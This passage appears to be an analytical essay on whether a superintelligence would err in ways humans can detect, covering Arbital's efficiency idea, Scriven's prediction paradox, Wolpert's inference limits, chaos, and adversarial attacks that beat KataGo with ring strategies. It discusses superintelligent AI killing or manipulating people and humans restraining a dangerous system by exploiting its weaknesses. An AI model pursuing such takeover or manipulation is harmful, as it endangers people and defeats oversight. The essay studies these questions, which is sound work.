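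Much of the audience could think of a better plan than Ultron's, and so could a language model. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether Ultron could have used more effective methods. It listed many, including engineering a virus. They anticipate the objection that GPT-4o got its answer from the internet, and reply that, in that case, Ultron was evidently not intelligent enough to try reading the internet.

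GPT-4o was asked for better methods, whereas Ultron would have had to raise the question itself. This gave GPT-4o only a small advantage, because any AI that plans has to compare its options. The example is more seriously limited because the flaw in Ultron's plan is obvious to ordinary moviegoers. It makes a superintelligence whose plans look foolish to everyone hard to believe in, but it is weak evidence about flaws that one specialist in a thousand might notice after a week's work.

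Arbital applies the same standard to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI follows a plan that you expect to make a million paperclips, and you have thought of one that you expect to make two million, you should conclude that either your plan has a flaw or the AI's will make more paperclips than you expected.

If a company did something that looked odd, you would probably conclude that its management had blundered. Stockfish has earned more respect as a planner, and *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also from the supplement, explains why it deserves so much. The rules of chess determine everything that can follow from a position, but nobody can work it all out, so an odd move by a much stronger player is evidence that the position contains something you haven't seen.

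This respect should depend on results. If the paperclip maximiser keeps choosing plans that look half as good as yours and keeps ending up with half as many paperclips, you no longer have reason to look for hidden cleverness in those plans. Arbital acknowledges that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains, so no agent has a record like Stockfish's in the world at large.

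### A proof from leftover errors

In the comments on Arbital's page, someone offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because if it knew about a bias it would correct it.
2. Predicting the errors that remain in one's own predictions is a task that superintelligences are, by definition, better at than humans.

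Suppose people can predict an error that remains in the superintelligence's answers. By premise 2, the superintelligence can predict it too. By premise 1, it would already have corrected the error. So there is no such error, and the superintelligence is efficient.

The main problem is premise 2. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a system to be much better than people at predicting its own errors in general but worse at it on some particular kind of question. The proof requires the system to predict its own errors at least as well as any person can on every question. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything has the same reason to doubt this. The proof therefore replaces a disputed claim about the system's answers with one about its knowledge of those answers, which is not much easier to believe.

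Premise 1 is also about errors the system *knows* about, while premise 2 is only that it *can* predict its error. The system might never have checked for a bias that it could find by checking. With limited computing power, it can't test every possible grouping of its past answers to see whether it does badly on one of the groups.

A more careful version of the proof replaces premise 2 with two conditions. The system must have all the information that the person has, and it must reason perfectly from that information. Call the true value X, the system's information S and the person's information H. A perfect reasoner's best estimate is the average of X over every possibility that its information leaves open, which mathematicians write as E[X | S]. From the person's point of view, the expected error in that estimate is

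E[X − E[X | S] | H] = E[X | H] − E[X | H] = 0.

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, a standard rule of probability. If S includes everything in H, then averaging the system's estimates over whatever the person doesn't know gives the person's own estimate. The person therefore has no reason to expect the system's answer to be too high or too low.

This version is valid, and it implies that a usable mistake requires either that the person has information the system lacks or that the system has failed to work out what follows from its own information. The second is possible for any system with finite computing power. In chess or mathematics, for instance, both sides may have all the relevant facts and differ only in which consequences they have worked out. A superintelligence would work out far more of them than a person would, but it might still miss one that the person has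 found.

Even the careful version of the argument doesn't apply to plans. A system that learns that its estimates tend to be 10 per cent too low can raise them without knowing why they were low. If it learns that its plans tend to be 10 per cent worse than the best ones available, it still has to think of the better plans. Arbital accordingly notes that an instrumentally efficient system must be able to think of any useful strategy that people can think of.

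Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, makes a more modest case in a reply in the same thread. He calls efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", and cites market prices and superhuman game-playing as precedents. He also concedes that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that moderately superhuman AI could defeat a badly prepared humanity without being efficient.

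### Mistakes at the edge of what it can do

The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* makes the opposing case. It argues that the part of intelligence that matters is knowing how to do things, which people learn mostly by trying and failing. Reading reduces the number of failures, but only because somebody else has tried something and written down what happened. A superintelligence that attempted something radically new would have nothing to read about it, so it would make mistakes, and more powerful technology would make them bigger. The author fears that it will kill everyone by accident, for example while experimenting with very advanced physics.

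Commenters on the post doubted that new things require so much failure. One thought that existing records contain far more practical knowledge than people have extracted from them, so a superintelligence might succeed at something nobody had attempted without running any new experiments. Another argued that it could learn from simulations. A simulation of matter contains millions of identical parts that all obey the same rules, so it has few numbers to fit and needs little data. The system could use simulated atoms to model molecules, molecules to model cells, and so on up to people and the whole world. This second argument is less convincing because each step up loses detail unless the system uses more computing power to keep it. Simulating anything large atom by atom would take vastly more computing power than brain emulations, which already seem to need a lot.

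The simplest reply compared humans with chimpanzees. Humans make mistakes constantly, but mostly at the edge of their abilities, where chimpanzees can't follow what they are doing. For example, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, but chimpanzees can't use it in their conflicts with humans.

In a reply to a commenter, the post's author agrees that people will not be able to recognise a superintelligence's errors, and that it will be able to kill us if it wants to. A superintelligence could therefore make frequent and disastrous mistakes and still be efficient relative to every human being. *Don't cut yourself on the jagged frontier*, a discussion on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion. One participant argues that if a human could find a safe way to test a black-hole reactor, a superintelligence could find an even better one. Another asks what happens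 if no human could find one either. In that case the reactor would still be dangerous, but no person would know how to warn about it.

However, people might be able to predict that a system will fail without knowing how. If an AI gives each of its experimental projects a 90 per cent chance of success, but only 60 per cent succeed, someone who has kept a record can subtract 30 percentage points from its next estimate without understanding the project. By Arbital's definition, the AI would not be epistemically efficient relative to that person. An AI that gave the same projects a 60 per cent chance would fail just as often, but its record would be no reason to correct its estimates.

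In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, Hua worries that the first AIs powerful enough to transform the world might be overconfident, and might build dangerous technology or a more powerful AI because they wrongly believed it was safe. A commenter replied that any agent worth being afraid of would notice its own overconfidence after a few bad experiences and learn to correct it. The correction takes almost no effort, since the agent only has to lower whatever confidence it would otherwise have had.

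Another commenter in the thread agreed that an AI could do this for any class of questions it chose. For example, to estimate the chance that a patient with crushing chest pain has raised troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood, the AI could collect old cases, test itself on them, and build a second model that adjusted its estimates to remove any bias it found. But it would have to decide to do so, and it would need the old cases. The commenter expected the first dangerous AIs to fall short of efficiency where people can get the true answers more easily than the AI can, or where people notice sooner that it does badly on some subcategory of question. They might also fall short on subjects that had never seemed worth checking until the world changed and made them important.

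The first commenter accepted that an early dangerous AI might not be efficient everywhere, and thought it more likely to predict poorly where it had little data than to be overconfident about everything. This seems right. An AI that has had thousands of its predictions checked can use the results to remove errors that people could foresee. When it tries something for the first time, there are no past results to correct it with. A person may know from similar ventures that first attempts usually go worse than planned, but a superintelligence would presumably know that too.

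### Knowing where the mistakes are

Being right occasionally when the AI is wrong helps little, as an example with numbers shows. An AI and a person each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 99 per cent of them right and the person gets 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the person is as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the ones it gets right.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
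|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 8,910 | 990 |
| **AI wrong** | 90 | 10 |

The person and the AI disagree on 1,080 questions, and the person is right on only 90 of them, or about 8 per cent. Anyone who knows only that the two disagree, including the person, should side with the AI.

Real errors probably aren't independent, but the person would still be right in only a small share of disagreements. Suppose the person gets 9,000 of 10,000 questions right overall, but only 50 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong, because hard questions are hard for both. The person is then right in 5 per cent of disagreements. If the AI's mistakes are instead so alien that the person catches every one, the person is right on 100 questions that the AI gets wrong, and the AI is right on 1,000 that the person gets wrong. The person's share is then 9 per cent, the highest possible at these levels of accuracy.

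Knowing which disagreements to look at would help. Suppose that, in the independent case, 60 of the 90 questions that only the person gets right fall in a class that people can recognise beforehand. In that class, only 10 questions are ones that the AI alone gets right, so a disagreement there favours the person by six to one. Everywhere else, the person is right in 30 disagreements and the AI in 980, so a disagreement favours the AI by about thirty-three to one.

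| Whose answer to use | Questions right |
|---|---|
| The person's, always | 9,000 |
| The AI's, always | 9,900 |
| The person's in the recognisable class, the AI's elsewhere | 9,950 |
| Whichever is right, if somebody could always tell | 9,990 |

Using the person's answers in that one class cuts the number of errors from 100 to 50. The person is no more accurate than before, and the improvement comes entirely from knowing where the AI tends to go wrong. A second person who had the same 90 right answers but couldn't recognise the class would be unable to improve on the AI's answers. On these questions, at least, the AI is efficient relative to the second person but not the first. Human players have found a class of this kind in superhuman Go programs, which badly misjudge certain positions.

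A researcher can easily mistake luck for a class of questions on which the person tends to beat the AI. In the original example, the person wins one disagreement in twelve, so the chance that the person was right in all of three randomly chosen disagreements is 1 in 1,728. Someone who sorted the results in a couple of thousand ways, by topic or length or time of day, would probably find some group of three in which the person was always right, even if the AI had no special weakness. People who search old share prices for a way to beat the market make the same mistake. A class in which the person wins 60 disagreements out of 70 can't plausibly be luck, but the only safe way to check a small class is to try it on new questions.

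A genuine class of questions that the AI gets wrong may not last, either. If the AI sees how those questions turned out, it can learn to answer them differently, much as a share price moves once traders have heard the news. People who want to rely on such a weakness therefore need one that the AI hasn't noticed or can't easily fix, and testing it on new questions may reveal it to the AI.

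## Are there questions that no simulator of people can get right?

People could rely on a weakness for longer if the system couldn't remove it by learning more or thinking harder. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that every possible predictor has such a weakness, because it can't predict the choice of a person who is set on doing the opposite of whatever it predicts.

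### Two lamps

Suppose Rosa, the plumber, sits in front of a red lamp and a green lamp and has to switch on exactly one of them at noon. At 11.59, a system that can simulate her perfectly announces which lamp she will choose. Rosa has decided to prove it wrong by switching on whichever lamp it doesn't name. The system may know exactly how she will respond to each announcement, but it can only announce red or green, and either prediction will be wrong.

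The system can still be right if it seals its written prediction in an envelope. Rosa then has no announcement to defy, so she picks a lamp for some other reason, which a perfect simulation would reproduce. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests this and a digital version, in which the predictor hands over an encrypted prediction beforehand and the key afterwards. Rosa can then check that the system didn't change its answer.

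The system can also know the truth while announcing something false. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a predictor that must announce 0 or 1, and announces 0 whenever it can find no correct answer. It knows that it will announce 0 and that the other party will therefore choose 1. Similarly, the system could announce "red" to Rosa and put the correct prediction, "green", in the envelope.

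So the lamps limit what the system can truthfully tell Rosa, but not what it can know about her. She hasn't outthought it, because she knows nothing about her choice that it doesn't. The trick also takes little intelligence. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a simple box with a red and a green light that does the same thing.

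Some announced predictions come true even though people react to them. Scriven discusses a result by economist Herbert Simon about election forecasts. Say a candidate's supporters get complacent, so she receives 66 per cent of the vote minus a tenth of whatever share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 50 per cent, she gets 61, and if he announces 70, she gets 59. But if he announces 60, she gets 60. Scriven replies that votes can jump. If many people change sides as soon as the forecast passes 50 per cent, the pollster may have no correct number to announce.

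Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f(P) is what people do when they hear it. In the pollster's case, P = 60 per cent is a solution. Rosa's rule makes the equation P = not-P, which has no solution.

### Predictions that nobody announces

Scriven wanted a stronger conclusion, which would cover the sealed envelope as well. His argument has three conditions:

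1. Rosa chooses rationally and is able to light either lamp.
2. She cares more about defeating the prediction than about anything else that depends on her choice.
3. She knows what information the system has about her, and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.

Suppose the system's information implies that Rosa will light the red lamp. She has the same information, so she can work out that the envelope contains "red", and she lights the green lamp. The prediction is then false, so Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about which lamp she will choose. In both cases, the system can't correctly infer her choice from it.

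One objection is that Rosa would have to do what the system predicted if it knew everything about her. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and tells him the guess, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After he has defied ten guesses, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of them matched, so he can be fairly sure he could defy the all-knowing predictor too.

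A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found an assumption that Scriven hadn't stated. His argument requires both sides to finish their calculations, but the system has to predict Rosa's calculation, and Rosa has to reproduce the system's. Suppose, for simplicity, that each side needs at least one more step than the other uses. If the system uses 1,000 steps, Rosa needs at least 1,001, and the system then needs at least 1,002, so they can never both finish. If only the system finishes, its prediction is correct, but if it doesn't finish, it has to guess.

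Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any given predictor there could be a person it can't predict, but they thought that for any given person there could also be a predictor that succeeds. Scriven needed a person whom no predictor could predict, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that such a person exists. The argument still fails if Rosa can calculate for as long as she likes, because the system could do the same, and both might calculate forever.

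*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a modern version of the part they accepted. For any deterministic prediction program that always finishes within a known time, it is possible to design an experiment that contains a copy of the program, runs it on a description of the experiment itself, and then sets a switch to the opposite of its prediction. The proof resembles Alan Turing's argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes the same resemblance in the case of the two lights.

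To do such an experiment, Rosa would have to run the whole predictor. She can't run a superintelligence in her head before noon, so she falls far short of Scriven's third condition. A superintelligence could easily meet that condition against her. If Rosa secretly wrote down which lamp she predicted the superintelligence would light, it could simulate her, learn her prediction and light the other one. The secret version of Scriven's argument therefore helps whichever side can simulate the other.

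The announced version doesn't have this problem. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to give its answer at a fixed time before the choice, which leaves Rosa a minute to hear it and react. Ismael likewise argues that extra speed and computing power don't help a predictor that has to reveal its answer. Rosa only needs to hear the answer before she acts.

Rummens and Cuypers also think Scriven confused what the facts imply with what a predictor inside the world can work out. If the universe is deterministic, the facts determine which lamp Rosa will light, and an imaginary observer outside the universe could foresee the whole episode, including the system's wrong announcement. A system inside the universe is in nearly the same position as that observer as long as its prediction doesn't noticeably affect her. Astronomers, for example, can calculate where Jupiter will be next year because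 their calculations hardly disturb it.

Acting on predictions may make them harder to keep secret. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who turns down a driver because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another accident, takes more care, and doesn't have one. Similarly, a person who noticed a superintelligence preparing for her next move could change the move. But she would have to notice, and the system may have predicted that too.

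### Sentences that one thinker can't assert

Rosa has to act to defeat the announcement, but some sentences cause trouble for a particular thinker without anyone doing anything. The philosopher J. R. Lucas believed that these sentences showed that people are more than machines.

Lucas's 1961 article "Minds, Machines and Gödel" relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false, and Gödel showed that the rules would then contradict themselves. So consistent rules can't prove the statement, which means it is true. Lucas argued that a machine limited to those rules could never prove the statement, but a person looking at the machine could see that it was true. He thought a person could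 do this for any machine, and concluded that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind.

C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with a sentence about Lucas, which in essence is:

*Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.*

If Lucas asserts the sentence, he commits himself to saying that he contradicts himself by doing so. Whiteley can assert it without difficulty, and so can everyone else, including a computer. But nobody would conclude that Whiteley's mind, or the computer, is superior to Lucas's mind. Lucas could reply with a similar sentence about Whiteley.

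Anyone can write such a sentence about any reasoner by changing the name. Rosa can consistently assert "The superintelligence cannot consistently assert this sentence," but the superintelligence cannot. If the sentence is changed to "No human being can consistently assert this sentence," the superintelligence can consistently assert it, while Rosa and anyone who might want to help her cannot. Every reasoner therefore faces at least one such sentence, so the sentences about machines give people no general advantage.

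Lucas's original example gives people even less of an advantage than this suggests. To see that Gödel's statement is true, a person has to know that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a superintelligence. A machine with enough arithmetic can prove that *if* its rules are consistent, the statement is true. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection to arguments like Lucas's in 1960. The machine could also add its own consistency as a rule and prove the statement outright, although the enlarged set of rules would have a new statement that it couldn't prove.

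These sentences are a strict counterexample to the dominance argument, which assumes that a system can always use the answer of a person it simulates. The system could simulate Rosa, hear her assert the sentence about the superintelligence, and agree that she was right. But it would contradict itself if it asserted the sentence too. No amount of data or computing power would change this, because the answer is correct only when someone else gives it.

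That exception is real but harmless. The system knows which sentence Rosa can assert and why she is right to assert it. She can't use the sentence to predict anything else the system will do, or to find a flaw in one of its plans.

### Alice and Bob

The physicist David Wolpert proved more general limits, which apply to any two things that try to predict each other. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an "inference device" as anything that can be set up to deal with a question and ends up with a yes or a no. The definition covers predicting, observing and remembering, and a scientist with a computer counts as an inference device. A device can *infer* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value.

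Wolpert proves that every device has something it can't infer. A simple example is the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both "yes" and "no" are wrong. As with the lamps, more knowledge wouldn't help. Wolpert points out that the device would fail even if someone had put the correct answer into its program beforehand, or if it answered after the event it was asked about.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates his result about pairs with two people. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes". At the same time, someone asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if his answer is the same as Alice's, and Alice is right only if her answer is the opposite of Bob's, so they can't both be right.

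| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

They can never both be right. More generally, two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. In a group of devices that are independent in this sense, at most one can infer all the rest. Scriven had drawn a similar conclusion about gods when he wrote, perhaps as a joke, that only monotheism is compatible with omniscience.

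The proof assumes almost nothing about physics. It would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices with unlimited computing power that could send signals faster than light. But it makes two important assumptions about what counts as inferring something. The device must be *guaranteed* to get the answer right, and this must hold even when someone deliberately picks the most awkward question. A predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 doesn't meet this standard, although it might be good enough for almost any purpose. Wolpert has a separate result about how the error rates of two devices constrain each other.

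The other assumption is that the devices are independent. The theorem doesn't apply if, for instance, Alice controls which questions Bob considers. A superintelligence might have that kind of control over a person who gets most of her information from it.

Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem gives people no advantage. Exactly one person is right in each row of the table, and it could be Alice every time. Wolpert's results allow a superintelligence to infer every human's answers while no human can infer its answers. The theorem would be more of an obstacle to two superintelligences trying to predict each other.

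### Weather in the brain

Chaos limits prediction differently, by making tiny measurement errors grow. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos would prevent even an unlimited intelligence from predicting some things. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on a place's usual weather.

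Much more accurate measurements make a forecast last only a little longer. If the error in a forecast starts at size e and doubles every T days, it grows to e × 2^(t/T) after t days. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E, it lasts for T × log₂(E/e) days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about ten doubling times, and measuring them a million times more accurately adds about twenty. If the error doubled every two days, the thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by about twenty days. Quantum mechanics also limits how accurate the measurements can be, so forecasts can't be extended this way indefinitely.

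Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in what a person does. Heninger and Johnson report that some small networks of neurons can behave chaotically but don't always do so. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, and it might have to emulate brains in much finer detail, perhaps down to individual proteins.

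This could stop a superintelligence from knowing which lamp Rosa will choose on a whim next month, but chaos alone doesn't give Rosa a better answer. She can't measure her own neurons any better than the system can, and she won't know her choice until she makes it. She may then know something the system doesn't, but only if it didn't observe the choice.

It also matters less for her ideas than for her choices, since a system that wants the washing-machine idea needs only one simulated Rosa to have it. In *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts post, a commenter argues more broadly that because brains reliably do difficult things, such as getting people to the Moon, they must rely on some principle that a program could also use. If chaos contributes anything, the commenter argues, a random number generator could contribute the same.

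Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos often leaves broad patterns predictable. A forecaster who can't say which days will be rainy next July may still know roughly how many there will be. They add that in some chaotic systems, even the broad patterns change unpredictably. If human societies are like that, a superintelligence might misjudge what people will be doing in twenty years, however many people it simulated, and the real people would have trouble correcting it.

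### Steering without an exact forecast

Several commenters on the post thought that Heninger and Johnson had put too much weight on prediction. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they find ways to cope with whatever comes. The path of a pinball is chaotic, so a good player tries to keep the ball where she can control it instead of calculating its whole path. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that don't depend on details it can't predict. A plan that only requires some light in the room, for example, works whichever lamp Rosa chooses.

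One commenter went further and argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can have a huge effect. Others replied that this works only for someone who knows the system's state accurately enough to choose the right push, and who keeps pushing. The replies seem right about a single nudge meant to control Rosa's behaviour a year later. They are less reassuring about an AI that talks to her every day, because it can see how she reacts and adjust.

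One commenter suggested that if chaos did wear away a system's influence over someone's thinking, "a nature retreat" might be enough to clear their mind. That would help people by putting them out of the system's reach, which is different from outthinking it. Another commenter doubted that unpredictability would protect people much, because human manipulators already do well without superintelligence. A con artist, for example, can succeed without knowing what the victim will say next.

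Another objection was that the post conflates two claims, since a superintelligence might be far from omniscient and still far above people. Sotala reaches much the same view in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, where he considers earlier writers' argument that an unpredictable world would make extra intelligence less and less useful. He agrees that the limits are real and probably apply to forecasts about societies as well as the weather, but points out that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them.

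He cites a comparison of professions by James Shanteau that helps to show how far people might be from the limit. Astronomers, chess masters and weather forecasters tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts tend to perform badly. Shanteau's explanation has more to do with feedback than with human behaviour being close to unpredictable, although many jobs in the second group involve judging what people will do. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, whereas a parole officer may not find out for years, if at all.

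A superintelligence could partly make up for poor feedback by testing itself on old cases. It might therefore predict people much better than any expert does now, while still falling well short of certainty. People could keep up only where their predictions are already close to the best possible. For example, someone who forecasts the rain on a particular day next year from historical averages may do as well as a superintelligence could, but she could do better only by luck.

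## What have people found that superhuman game programs missed?

Board games are one of the few fields where people can test these arguments against systems far better than themselves. Chess programs have been stronger than every human since at least 2005, and Go programs overtook people about a decade later. In both games, the rules determine who won.

### Move 78

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing the fourth game.

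AlphaGo contained a predictive model of human experts. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the program's designers first trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from experts' games, until it could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network, the "value network", estimated who would win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo played out many continuations, using the policy network to suggest moves and the value network to judge the resulting positions.

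In game four, AlphaGo was building a large territory in the centre when Lee placed a stone in the middle of it at move 78. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played some strange moves that lost more points, as the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes, and resigned.

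AlphaGo had failed to predict the move, which probably left it unprepared, and it also misjudged the position after the move was played. At each step, AlphaGo's search scored moves by their results so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), and favoured those with high scores. P was the policy network's probability for the move, and n was the number of times the search had already tried it. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 got about the same bonus as a 20 per cent move that the search had tried 2,000 times, so the search rarely explored the unlikely move unless the likelier ones turned out badly.

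But that doesn't explain the program's mistake at move 79, because by then it could study the position directly. An emulation of Lee would have helped, since it would have played move 78 and then shown what he meant to do next, but a network that predicts an expert's next move is much more limited than an emulation.

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 may have been right. If only one expert in 10,000 would play the move, a good predictor of experts should rate it as very unlikely, but Lee was much better than most experts. AlphaGo itself had played a similarly surprising move in game two, and Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers also put the chance of a human playing that one at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could choose moves that its model of people rated as unlikely, but this didn't protect it when a person played such a move.

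Lee's move wouldn't work on every strong program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells Go analysis, found that the later program KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after it. After the game, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said it was hard to know when and where "holes" in the program's knowledge would occur, according to the news site beSUCCESS. Lee had found one of these holes, but if he had a way to find more, it didn't help him win game five.

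### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

A few years later, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They found a weakness that can be exploited almost every time.

Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, so when they look ahead they choose the opponent's moves as they would choose their own. The attacking program instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough. The researchers trained it only on its own side of these games because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

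The first attack worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computer Go uses. The researchers blocked this attack by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They then trained another attacker from scratch, which found a more serious weakness.

This second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, long after a human player would have seen the danger.

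The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Examining more positions helped only a little. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the time with ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Like the improved chess program imagined in the *Dreams of AIXI* thread, it exploits one opponent that its makers could run as often as they liked. It learned very little about playing anyone else.

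### What a person learned from it

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the researchers. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

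A program found this weakness, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training, and a person then learned to exploit it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, had used it as a sparring partner and to analyse their games. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

Pelrine did add something the attacker lacked, an understanding of why the strategy worked. The attacker won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Its search still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero too, at a setting that normally makes it far stronger than any human, and other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

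In these positions KataGo is neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to Pelrine. When a ring is almost surrounded and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent, he knows that this is much too high, and he can find a better move for KataGo than the one it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares advise doubting your own analysis when a far stronger player seems to have blundered. That advice would mislead Pelrine here, although it would still be good advice about the rest of the game.

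Pelrine had an advantage across a recognisable class of questions, while Lee had one in only a single position. A weaker party needs such a class to correct a stronger one. A class is also much more useful than a single position to someone trying to restrain a dangerous system, because they can plan around it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness through training. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games (at first 0.08 per cent) started from positions with a ring in them. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker began winning again with slightly different rings.

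Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that processes the whole board differently from KataGo's. They chose it because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network might use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and so misjudge large rings. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

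| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
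| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used a ring except the one in the first row, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from taking a stone back. The separate attacker that won 81 per cent of its games needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the program it beat.

With the defences, attackers generally had to work harder and won less often than against the original KataGo. Each defended program became good at stopping the particular attacks it had practised against, but didn't learn the general idea. People find the different rings about equally easy to deal with and can explain the defence to a beginner, whereas the programs treated a ring with a new shape or a different group inside it almost as a new problem. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry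 out several of the new attacks.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. The researchers therefore think that a Go program might become safe if someone found a way to generate varied attacks for training with much less computing. They also suggest programs that keep learning during an attack.

The best human player needs help to beat KataGo unless there is a particular weakness to exploit. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, beat it two games to one in a three-game match. He started with two extra stones, which gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Another Chinese report, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), adds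 that KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. After losing the first game badly, Shin avoided fights and protected his lead.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done it years earlier while giving the program a head start. Shin is surely a much better player of ordinary Go than Pelrine. He might have found Pelrine's strategy harder to use in 2026, after KataGo's developer had spent years able to train against it, but the contrast shows that exploiting a weakness like this depends little on general skill.

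### Chess positions that can't change

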